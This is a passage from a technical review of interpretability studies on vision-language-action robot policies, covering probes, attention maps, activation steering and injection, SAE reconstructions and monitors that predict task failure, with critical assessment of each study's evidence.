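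However, the instruction already names the object. Before the first layer, the LIBERO-Object instructions produce only ten different averages, one per object, regardless of the scene, so a probe could tell them apart perfectly without any processing by the policy. Each layer then adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the name would probably remain readable in later layers.

The probes were just as accurate before the policies were fine-tuned on these tasks, which fits this explanation. The result rules out the possibility that fine-tuning erased the name from the instruction tokens, but it doesn't show that the policy had connected the name to an object in the image.

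Separate probes on the same hidden states identified the scene almost perfectly. This is more informative about the policy's processing because the words do not describe the scene, so attention must have brought that information from the images. But each scene always had the same starting image, so these probes only had to distinguish ten images in simulation and six in the real world.

### The instruction's share and the map

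Jiang and colleagues estimated how much the instruction contributes to the movement. They summed the value-weighted attention over all heads and layers, then measured the length of the resulting vector. The table shows the instruction tokens' share of the total.

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

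The researchers call the instruction's contribution weak because images or the robot's state contribute more. Whether it is weak depends on whether one compares totals or averages per word and patch. "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" has ten words, while two camera images have 512 patches. If π0.5's instruction contributed 26% and the patches contributed the rest, each word would contribute about 18 times as much as each patch on average.

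The share also excludes any effect the instruction has through the image tokens, the route π0.5 seemed to rely on in Shi and colleagues' knockout experiments on LIBERO-Goal. The instruction could therefore fully determine which task the robot performs even if its direct contribution is small.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at attention from the object's name to the camera image. They show one example from π0.5, where the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The attention stays on the tomato sauce, and the robot picks it up under both instructions.

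### From target to scene

The researchers also studied how fine-tuning rearranges the instruction representations. They used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a plane and tries to keep similar ones together. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's representations clustered by the object named in the instruction. Afterwards, they still clustered by object in the first layer, but clustered by scene in the middle layers. In the last layer, they were more scattered, with some grouping by object.

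UMAP plots can distort distances, so the researchers also measured the change with a matrix factorization. They stacked the representations from before and after fine-tuning into one matrix and approximated it with 12 shared patterns:

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{\text{before}} \\ X_{\text{after}} \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} A_{\text{before}} \\ A_{\text{after}} \end{bmatrix} B^{\top} .$$

The columns of $B$ are the patterns, and the nonnegative entries of $A$ give the strength of each pattern for each combination of scene and named object. Both versions of the policy share the patterns, so one can compare what each pattern responds to before and after.

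For each pattern, the researchers predicted its strength from the scene alone, from the named object alone and from both. The corresponding $R^2$ values are $R^2_S$, $R^2_T$ and $R^2_{ST}$. They then calculated

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_T, \qquad U_{\text{target}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_S ,$$

which measure how much each factor explains that the other does not. Suppose the scene alone explains 10% of a pattern's variation, the named object 80%, and both together 90%. Then $U_{\text{scene}}$ is 0.10 and $U_{\text{target}}$ is 0.80. If the figures after fine-tuning are 70%, 15% and 85%, the values become 0.70 and 0.15.

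After fine-tuning, the named object accounts for less of the variation and the scene accounts for more, although probes can still identify both. All 12 patterns moved in this direction at every layer analysed from layer 2 onwards.

This result does not measure how poorly the policy connects words to objects, because the position of the BBQ sauce depends on the combination of the name and the scene, and the formula only adds their separate effects. Much of the information about where the named object is would therefore be in the unexplained remainder, $1 - R^2_{ST}$. A policy that located every named object correctly would also need to use information about the scene. Applying the same analysis to a policy that reliably follows changed instructions would show whether the shift towards the scene is connected with the failure. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that either the shift or the attention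 map causes the failure.

### When the probe and the map disagree

In the BBQ-sauce example, the probe identifies the BBQ sauce, but the attention map highlights the tomato sauce, which the robot takes. This is weak evidence that the policy interprets the instruction correctly but attends to the wrong object, or that attention is the better guide to behaviour, because the probe's input almost guarantees its success and the map covers only one change of object.

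BBQ sauce also seems to be an unusual case. Zhang and colleagues compared the attention each of five objects received when the instruction named it with the most it received when the instruction named something else. In all ten frames tested, the alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice each drew more attention when named, while the BBQ sauce drew less.

Their five scenes with a changed instruction show a different pattern from the tomato-sauce map. Attention from the requested object's name was 4.5 times the image average on that object, 2.3 times on the object in the requested object's training position, and 1.0 times on the scene's original target. Yet π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes in these scenes, so attention from an object's name is an unreliable guide to what the robot will pick up.

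Zhang and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 connects the name to the image, using a better method than the instruction-token probe. They changed only the object's name and measured how much the keys and values of each image token changed. Image patches do not contain the name, so any change must have reached them through attention. In all ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the patches showing the two named objects changed more than the patches showing neither, by a median factor of 1.6 to 1.9 for the keys. In π0, the earlier policy, the patches showing the named objects changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much as the others.

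π0.5 thus carries the name to the correct parts of the image, and the knockout experiments in the same study indicate that it also uses this information. Information about the named object can therefore influence the arm and still lose to a stronger influence.

### What a probe at the action tokens would add

The action tokens are a better place to look for the gap that Jiang and colleagues describe. In π0.5, these tokens start as random noise and contain no words, so a probe could identify the named object from them only if attention had brought them that information. The action lens already uses their hidden states, so the same recordings could supply the probe's data.

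The experiment would keep the scene and the noise fixed, change the named object, and test the probe on scenes not used to fit it. It would need to include only trials where the arm still reached for the original object. Otherwise the probe could predict the named object from the direction of movement, which the action tokens also represent.

If the probe succeeded in those trials, the named object would be decodable where the policy computes the movement, even though another object controls that movement. If it failed, the information might be lost between the instruction tokens and the action tokens, or it might be present in a form a linear probe can't read. Probes on the instruction tokens can't distinguish these cases.

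Results from another policy suggest the experiment is feasible. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that MolmoBot's action expert represents the target's position in a three-dimensional subspace. It also distinguishes representations of the world's state from representations of the coming action, and warns that a probe's accuracy does not show which kind it decodes.

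It also matters which of the other tokens a study examines. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* replaced hidden states in three VLAs and found that, in early to middle layers, the object's noun determines which object the robot chooses. In later layers, other text tokens carry information about where to reach, and in π0.5 the image tokens do too. Averaging over the whole instruction, as Jiang and colleagues did, mixes tokens that play different roles.

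### A correct position and a misplaced hand

A robot can also fail when the instruction is unchanged but the objects have moved. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark that varies the lighting, cameras, object layout and other conditions.

Their probe predicts the three-dimensional positions of the task-relevant objects. They averaged the image tokens' hidden states at layer 8 into a 4-by-4 grid and compressed the result to 1,024 numbers. A neural network with four hidden layers then predicted the positions from these numbers. They trained it on 50,000 simulator-labelled frames from the policy's own rollouts.

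In 300 episodes with changed layouts, the researchers compared the probe's error with the distance between the target and where the gripper first closed.

| Episodes | Probe's error | Hand's distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

When the robot failed, its hand was on average about a third of a metre from the target, but the probe could still locate the target to within roughly 10 cm (10.4 cm, although the paper's text gives 12.4 cm). The probe's error was about three times as large in failed episodes as in successful ones, so these layouts may also have been harder for the policy to perceive.

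This probe avoids the weakness of the instruction-token probes, because the target's coordinates appear nowhere in the text. But the image tokens come from a picture of the target, and a large nonlinear probe could learn to locate objects from almost any good image representation. The study doesn't compare layer 8 with the output of the vision encoder. $R^2$ peaked at 0.968 at layer 8 and fell to 0.934 at layer 28, as one would expect if the information came from the image and later layers gradually transformed it.

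The researchers conclude that the failure lies exclusively in the action head, which outputs the movements, but their evidence does not locate it that precisely. The policy could fail to select the right object, or to pass its position to the action tokens, in any of the 24 layers after layer 8. Probes at the last input token reached an $R^2$ of 0.886 at layer 20, but the researchers did not report the probes' accuracy in the failed episodes.

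The probe is also part of a recovery system that detects missed grasps by comparing the hand's movement with the object's predicted position. After a first failure, the system pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. If the robot fails again in the same area, the system keeps the hand out of that area. Success on LIBERO-plus rose from 69.6% to 74.1%, and from 74.2% to 80.9% with changed layouts.

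The improvement shows that an external controller can use positions decoded from the policy. It does not show whether the policy itself uses them, because the system corrects the robot's commands and leaves the hidden states unchanged. Some of the gain may also come from pushing the hand away from a failed grasp, which would help even without an accurate estimate of the object's position. Triggering the same corrections from the gripper's sensors alone would show how much the probe adds.

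## What happens when hidden states are changed while the robot runs?

A probe may find a target's location in the hidden states even when the robot misses the target, but only changing the policy's internal states can show whether the policy uses that location. Researchers change them in three ways. In this invented example, a token has the hidden state $h = (3, 2)$, and the direction $d = (1, 0)$ tracks the height of the hand. In another rollout, A, the same token had the hidden state $h^A = (-1, 4)$.

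| Method | Edit | New state | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h + \alpha d$, here with $\alpha = 2$ | (5, 2) | A push along $d$ is enough to alter the behaviour |
| Ablation | $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$ | (0, 2) | The policy needed what lay along $d$ |
| Activation injection | $h^A$ | (−1, 4) | If the robot now behaves as in A, A's state is enough to cause that |

Steering and injection test sufficiency, while ablation and attention knockout test necessity. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret because the policy may hold the same information elsewhere. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang removed single SAE features from five VLAs. The success rate did not change in 28 to 92% of cases, depending on the policy.

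Any change in a robot's movement also changes its next camera image. The policy may therefore correct a small deviation, or the deviation may grow until the robot fails.

### Neurons for "slow" and "low"

In each layer, the small network that processes tokens separately is called the feed-forward layer. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i ,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ for the input $x$, and $w_i$ is that neuron's "value vector". A value vector has the same length as a hidden state, so one can apply the model's word readout to it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, named neurons in this way, after the words that scored highest. To steer, they chose a group of neurons with related names and held their activity at a fixed value, whatever the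 input.

In OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, the hand moved 27.7% farther on average with "fast" neurons held active than with "slow" ones. The standardised differences ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the hand moved slightly farther with the "slow" neurons. Holding a group of "up" neurons active also increased the hand's movement along the y axis, but height in LIBERO is normally the z axis.

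They then fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, for a UR5 robot arm. In 75 demonstrations the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at one of three heights, and in 120 it carried a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds. The instructions mentioned neither height nor speed. Holding six "low" neurons active produced the lowest paths, and holding a group named for "slow" and "safe" active produced the slowest movements. Adding such words to the instruction had less effect, and activating six random neurons had hardly any.

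The "high" and "fast" neurons made no clear difference either. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its normal movement as high and fast, but those neurons may not control height and speed. The speed test was also less realistic than the height test, because the arm always executed the unsteered movement while the steered versions only predicted what they would have done from the same observations.

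*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts neurons' activity with a feedback controller, instead of holding it at a fixed value regardless of how the robot responds. This improved steering but could still leave task success below its best, so the method also includes a controller trained by reinforcement learning to balance steering and task success.

In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues steered Magma, a VLA built on the language model Llama 3. They inserted an existing SAE at layer 25, which had been trained on Llama 3's activations on text and not on robot data. They collected pairs of simulated scenes that differed in whether the gripper should open or close, and averaged the difference between the SAE's codes for the two scenes. Adding this average difference while the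 robot ran made the gripper open more often.

The result suggests that a dictionary learned from text can still describe useful directions in a VLA. It is weaker evidence that the text features kept their meanings, because the steering direction came from robot scenes. Steering with one feature had a large effect on the gripper but also changed the activity of many other features. The edit replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, so some of the effect could come from reconstruction error. In Jin and colleagues' tests, reconstruction error alone was enough to make OpenVLA fail.

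### Steering only as far as needed

Buurmeijer and colleagues combined a linear probe, which they call an observer, with a controller that makes the smallest edit needed. The probe reads a property $\hat\xi = w \cdot x + b$ from the average $x$ of the backbone's hidden states. If the reading exceeds a chosen maximum, the controller adds

$$u = \frac{\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

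to every token. It does the equivalent for readings below a minimum, and otherwise does nothing. If the probe reads a lift of 16 cm and the limit is 10 cm, the edit lowers the reading by exactly 6 cm. As with Bhardwaj and colleagues' edit to task progress, the formula guarantees only the probe's reading, so the researchers had to run the robot to learn whether it would lift the object less.

In 100 simulated rollouts per method, π0.5 kept its lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm much more often with the controller, and most tasks still succeeded. Clipping the commanded movement also worked well, so steering has little practical advantage for height. Steering is more useful for choices that limiting movement cannot enforce. The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which π0.5 made the preferred choice. The bottle had 100 simulated rollouts, and each of the others had 50 real ones.

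| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Take a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

For the mug, the controller overcame a clear preference for the rim. The object choices, however, were nearly even before steering, so a small change could decide them. This may be why value vectors also worked well with the bowls. A direction for "banana" could also represent the place where the banana usually lay. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to the probe, and moving the objects between rollouts would show whether the effect depends on the object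 or its location.

In an earlier version of their paper, Buurmeijer and colleagues described movement-related features in OpenVLA as poorly linearly separable. In the latest version, they find linearly decodable information in all four policies they studied, including OpenVLA, but they test steering in complete rollouts only on π0.5.

OpenVLA's choice of target may be harder to change. In 100 cases, *STAGE* (2026) replaced hidden states at layer 16 with those from an instruction naming a different target. The actions for the two instructions were 1.29 apart on average. The replacement moved the action by 1.14 but left it 1.34 from the action for the new target, and it brought the two closer in only 37% of cases. *STAGE* treats this as a preliminary check, but it illustrates how an edit can change movement substantially without transferring the goal.

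### Running one task with another's hidden states

Grant and colleagues made a much larger edit. They recorded a successful rollout of task A, then gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B while overwriting some of its hidden states with A's at every step. In π0.5, they replaced the states of all 50 action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. They then checked whether the robot's movements were closer in direction to those from A or B.

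The table shows percentages of episodes. The main measure excludes near-ties, in which the movements resembled A and B almost equally.

| Policy | Episodes | Followed A, near-ties excluded | Followed A, all cases | Completed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
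| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

(For X-VLA and GR00T, the "all cases" column covers fewer episodes and uses the hand's velocity instead of the policy's commands.)

Only π0.5 followed A in nearly all episodes under both counts. The researchers attribute the low figure for SmolVLA, a policy with 450 million parameters, to the way its backbone and action expert alternate. But the edit was also weaker on SmolVLA, because it replaced only what each feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state.

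Injecting random vectors of the same length into π0.5 gave results close to chance, with 45.5% of 200 episodes classified as A, so the content of A's states matters. In a test that mixed A's and B's states, 4 of 35 episodes followed A when A's states made up a quarter of the mixture, and 34 of 35 did when A's states made up half.

But a robot can count as following A without retracing A's path. When the researchers shuffled the order of A's recorded states, the robot still counted as following A in 47 of 54 episodes. They also compared the shapes of complete paths, allowing for differences in timing. By this stricter measure, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to A.

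The effect also appeared on a real UR10e arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and exchanged hidden states between two of them, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When given the toy instruction and the block task's states, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When given the block instruction and the toy task's states, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the other eight. The arm never performed the uninstructed task in 49 trials without injection, and it did so once in 48 trials with random vectors injected.

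### Stored coordinates or a replayed movement?

The researchers next took the object needed for the injected task and moved it 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and then released. The gripper closed on air or, if another block was there, picked up the wrong block.

Grant and colleagues infer that the injected states represent a "coordinate-bound motor program" and not a concept of the object. They argue that if the states meant "pick up the toy", the policy should have used its cameras to find the toy in its new position. The robot went to the old position, so they conclude that the states specify a place.

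This inference assumes that some later part of the policy could still have looked for the toy. After the last layer of the action expert, only the readout remains, and it converts each token's state into a movement direction without attending to the image. The paper's own appendix works out what follows. For task A, the directions that π0.5 predicts during flow matching turn the starting noise $\epsilon_A$ into the action $a_A$, so they add up to $a_A - \epsilon_A$. Injection makes the policy repeat them from a different starting point, so the result is

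$$a = \epsilon_B + (a_A - \epsilon_A).$$

Suppose A's command was 0.30 and its starting noise was −0.50. If the new noise is 0.20, the robot receives 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.00. If the new noise is also −0.50, the robot receives A's original command of 0.30, whatever the cameras show. The researchers confirmed in simulation that the commands match exactly, and they reused A's noise on the real arm.

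The arm was therefore replaying A's commands. A recording of motor commands would also have sent it to the old position 50 times out of 50. A policy with a perfect concept of the toy would have done the same, because it would already have turned that concept into a movement by the last layer. The displaced-object result shows that the final states contain a movement, but not how the policy arrived at it.

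The same explanation covers another of the paper's results. π0.5 followed A in 54 of 54 episodes whether the researchers had fine-tuned it on all their LIBERO-Goal data or on a tenth of it. Replaying the output would work equally well in both cases. (In simulation they did not match the noise, which added large random errors to individual commands. These errors probably averaged out over an episode.)

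The trials without injection are more informative about how π0.5 normally behaves. When the researchers gave it the instruction for the task with the displaced object, it reached for that object, so it was using the object's current position, not only a stored one.

Other evidence does support the idea that π0.5 stores object positions from training. On LIBERO-PRO, moving the objects cuts its success from at least 92% to between 8 and 38%. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that π0.5's gripper often closed where the named object had stood in training. The study also found a second route, through which the instruction guides the arm to the object's current position. π0.5 probably uses both stored positions and this second route, and injection at the last two layers cannot distinguish between them.

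An edit at an earlier layer could do so, because the later layers would still receive the new scene. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* made such edits and found that location information appeared late, which suggests that the policies work out the location from the scene. But the experiment covered only the start of each episode, with 13 pairs of objects in two possible positions. A stricter experiment would record a goal with the object in one place, then inject that goal into a scene where the object is somewhere new.

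### Does the backbone choose the goal?

Grant and colleagues also argue that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. For their best evidence, they replaced the instruction with function words of the same length, then edited the backbone's hidden states to try to restore the original goal. In π0.5 and SmolVLA, they overwrote the states at the instruction tokens with averages recorded under the true instruction. In the other policies, they added the average difference between the states under the true instruction and those under the function words. The table shows successes on the chosen task.

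| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Function words, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Edit for the chosen task | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Edit for another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

In four of the five policies, information in the backbone is enough to set the goal. In π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 gave 113 successes in 150 trials. Because layer 2 is so early in the network, this edit is close to putting the instruction back. The researchers also recorded the states in the same scene, so the edit could carry either the object's identity or its usual position. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

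The evidence about the action expert is weaker. Injecting A's states into SmolVLA's expert made the arm follow A in 78.6% of episodes. Injecting them into the backbone did so in 25.6%, and more often made the arm stall. But the expert is closer to the output, so editing it would tend to reproduce A's movement more faithfully however the backbone and expert divide the work.

Probes identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the best layer of π0.5's backbone and 62.6% from the last layer of its expert. The gap narrows to 10 points when comparing their best layers and 6 when comparing their last. In SmolVLA, probes recovered far more of the robot's physical state from the expert than from the backbone, which fits the proposed split.

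In another test on π0.5, the researchers exchanged only 20 of the 1,024 coordinates in the expert's last layer, choosing those that best distinguished the goals. The robot still completed task B in every trial for three of five task pairs. Exchanging the 15 coordinates most closely tied to movement gave the same pattern, so both edits may have been too small to matter. The first result is therefore only weak evidence that the policy does not use the decodable goal.

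### What an empty instruction does

An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reported that policies did as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one, and concluded that the language pathway is "read but not used". The latest version reports that success rates drop sharply on some suites when the instruction is empty. The table shows success rates (%) with each instruction.

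| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 98.0 → 12.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 | – | 83.0 → 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – | – |

(Each π0.5 figure covers 500 episodes, but these repeat one starting layout for each of ten tasks.)

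In both versions, linear probes could distinguish the kinds of instruction with about 99% accuracy. In the earlier version, this seemed to show that the policies represented language but ignored it. The new success rates no longer support the claim that they ignored it. The probe accuracy was never strong evidence that the policies understood the instructions, since the instructions are part of the input.

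The latest version still argues that language becomes necessary only when the scene leaves the task open. That fits LIBERO-Goal, but π0.5 also loses 59 points in LIBERO-Object, where the scene identifies the task. An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input. On the same suite, π0.5 succeeded about twice as often with Jiang and colleagues' random sentences, which also contained no information about the task. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions but much less to instructions naming objects not in the scene.

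Grant and colleagues present another experiment as evidence that vision dominates language. They gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected backbone states recorded from runs with the correct instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal and from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object. But in π0.5 the image tokens attend to the instruction, so the injected states contained information about the goal as well as the scene. The recovery is therefore better evidence that the backbone encodes the goal than that vision outweighs language.

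### A good reconstruction that stops the robot

Hidden states can also be replaced with their SAE reconstructions. Grant and colleagues trained two SAEs for each layer of π0.5's action expert. One reconstructed each of the 50 action tokens separately, while the other reconstructed their average and wrote the same result back to all 50. The unedited policy succeeded in 89.9% of rollouts. Over 1,440 rollouts each, success was 81.3% with the per-token SAEs and 3.3% with the averaging SAEs, even though the averaging SAEs explained over 95% of the variance.

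A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Two action tokens have the states (1, 5) and (1, −5), so their average is (1, 0). An SAE can reconstruct this average perfectly, but writing the average back to both tokens erases the difference between them. In π0.5, such differences distinguish the first movement in a chunk from the last.

Averaging was about as harmful in OpenVLA-OFT, where success was 7.3% with averaging and 80.1% without it. It made little difference in SmolVLA and GR00T, and in X-VLA it raised success from 50.6% to 80.4%. How the result is written back also matters. In one OpenVLA-OFT test, adding the SAE's edit to the original states instead of replacing them raised success from 0% to 73.3%. The researchers did not try this on π0.5.

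The collapse therefore doesn't invalidate all work that uses averaged states. Swann and colleagues also averaged over tokens to find their pre-grasp and transport features, but they steered by adding one direction to every token, which keeps the differences between tokens.

### Unfamiliar states and ordinary use

A common objection to large edits is that they put the network in states it would never reach by itself. Grant and colleagues tested this in π0.5 using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much normal states vary in each direction. At layer 16, the average distance from the centre was 46.9 for injected states and 18.0 for normal ones. Only 0.4% of the injected states fell within the range that contains 95% of normal states. Part of the gap arose because the normal sample left out the tasks that supplied the injected states. With those tasks included, the distances were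 32.9 and 20.0.

They reply that random vectors lie at least as far from the usual hidden states and do not make the robot follow A. This rules out unfamiliarity as the cause of A's movements, but it does not explain why the robot stops doing B. Random vectors also cut success on B, from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to 0% on LIBERO-Object. The near-zero success rates on B across all five policies are therefore weak evidence that A's states carried a competing task.

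Smaller edits avoid some of this problem, but a direction that changes behaviour when a researcher edits the hidden state along it may play no part in ordinary behaviour. Häon and colleagues, for example, held their neurons at a value of 10 throughout each rollout. If the "slow" neurons are normally almost inactive, steering slows the robot through a mechanism that the policy doesn't use when it moves slowly without steering.

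The training demonstrations had three speeds under the same instruction, so a researcher could check whether the "slow" neurons are more active in slow unsteered rollouts than in fast ones. The researcher could then ablate those neurons and see whether the slow rollouts speed up more than they do when other, equally active neurons are ablated.

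## Which kind of evidence better predicts errors?

Researchers can also compare hidden states with attention weights without editing either, by recording both while the robot works and testing which better predicts failure. Yang and Mokalla did this with π0.5 on LIBERO tasks in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. For each episode, they summarised the attention to the image tokens and applied two kinds of probe to the action expert's hidden states, one to predict the direction of movement and the other to predict the state of the gripper.

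The direction probe's confidence was the strongest sign of failure. The attention summaries also predicted failure, and the gripper probes predicted it less well. A probe is confident when it gives one answer a high probability, for example 0.9 for "left" instead of 0.4 for "left" and 0.35 for "forward". Yang and Mokalla compared this confidence with that of probes trained on random labels, and with the distance between an episode's hidden states and the average for successful episodes. They found that the real direction labels mattered, so the confidence probably measures more than how unusual the hidden states are.

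The abstract ranks the signals but gives no scores, so the hidden states' lead could be large or small. The probes were also trained on labelled movements, whereas the attention summaries are plain statistics. A different summary of the same attention weights might have done better.

### Finding an object and describing it

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, vision-language models that answer questions about photographs but do not control robots. The questions were about the colour, material or shape of a named object.

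To read the hidden states, the researchers applied a logit lens to the tokens for the image patches that show the object. At each layer, they measured what share of the competing words ranked below the correct one. If "red" outranks seven of eight other colours at a patch, that patch scores 0.875. For attention, they measured how strongly the word for the object or property attends to patches inside and outside the object's region. In both cases, a trained classifier combined the scores from all layers. The table gives AUROC for LLaVA and then Qwen.

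| What the classifier had to detect | Attention | Word ranks in hidden states | Linear probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's region | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.81 | – |
| Colour | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Material | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.86 |

Attention was better than hidden states for locating the object but worse for describing it. This is expected, since an attention weight is a single number per patch and contains no description of the patch.

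These scores measure how well each method detects something in the photograph, not how well it predicts a wrong answer. Veikherman and colleagues used attention to check for the object and word ranks to check for the property. They found evidence of both in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. A monitor that warned only when evidence of either was absent would therefore have missed most of the errors. The researchers also gave the method the correct answer, so they were explaining errors after the fact.

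Because their probe can be wrong, they calculated a lower bound as well. Let $\mu$ be the share of errors in which the model really encoded the evidence, and $n$ the share in which the probe found none. They added noise to the object and measured the share $n_-$ of the same errors in which the probe now found nothing. They assume that the probe would find nothing at least this often when the evidence is truly missing. It follows that

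$$n \ge n_-(1-\mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{n}{n_-} .$$

The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. In a further test, increasing the attention from the text to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it had not, which supports the distinction between the two groups.

### Failure signals in OpenVLA's hidden states

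In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA from 50 starting layouts for each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. Of the 500 rollouts, 51.6% succeeded, and the researchers held out 95 for testing. They averaged the layer-0 hidden states over the image tokens and then over the last 40 steps. At each time step, a separate logistic regression used this average to predict whether the rollout would fail. A second set of regressions used 2,048 SAE features instead.

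Over all test frames, AUROC was 0.80 with the raw hidden states and 0.81 with the SAE features. Ahmed and colleagues found a similarly small difference with their monitor.

A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored the simulator to various points in the failed rollouts and let OpenVLA continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested point after which no continuation succeeded. Four attempts give only a rough estimate, because a state with a 25% chance of success would produce four failures 32% of the time.

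| Alarm threshold (probability of failure) | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The only baseline predicted the more common outcome at each time step. Each task's success rate would have been a much better baseline, because OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Ranking all 500 rollouts by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of 0.70. The classifiers scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps. Before the point of no return, they scored 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw hidden states. The classifiers may therefore have done little more than recognise the difficult tasks from their scenes.

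Elapsed time also raises the overall figure of 0.80, which pools all time steps. The late steps come mostly from failures because successful rollouts have already ended, so the classifier for a late step can learn to predict failure for that reason alone.

A single feature can also appear to predict failure because it is active in a task that usually fails. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 467 was most active, 29 failed, but all 30 came from the moka-pot task, where 88% of rollouts fail. Feature 480 is more informative. Of the 30 rollouts in which it was most active, 29 also failed, but they came from four tasks, and the feature was most active when the arm had nearly stopped moving beside an object.

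### Attention compared with a successful rollout

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built a failure monitor from attention and tested it on four policies in LIBERO-Goal. They used gradient-weighted attention and calculated each object's share of the map,

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o} ,$$

where $a_p$ is the weight on patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of the patch that object $o$ covers. They then reduced the shares to four numbers,

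$$f = (\sqrt{u}, \sqrt{m}, \sqrt{r}, \sqrt{g}) ,$$

for the named objects, their strongest competitor, all remaining objects and the gripper. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate". If the bowl and plate together get 0.36 of the attention, the stove 0.16, the other objects 0.09 and the gripper 0.04, then $f$ is (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2).

The monitor compares the sequence of these vectors with the sequence from a successful rollout. Because one grasp may take longer than another, it uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in a rollout to several in the other. If $c(i,j)$ is the difference between moment $i$ of the new rollout and moment $j$ of the reference, the cost of the best match up to that point is

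$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\, D(i,j-1),\, D(i-1,j-1)\} .$$

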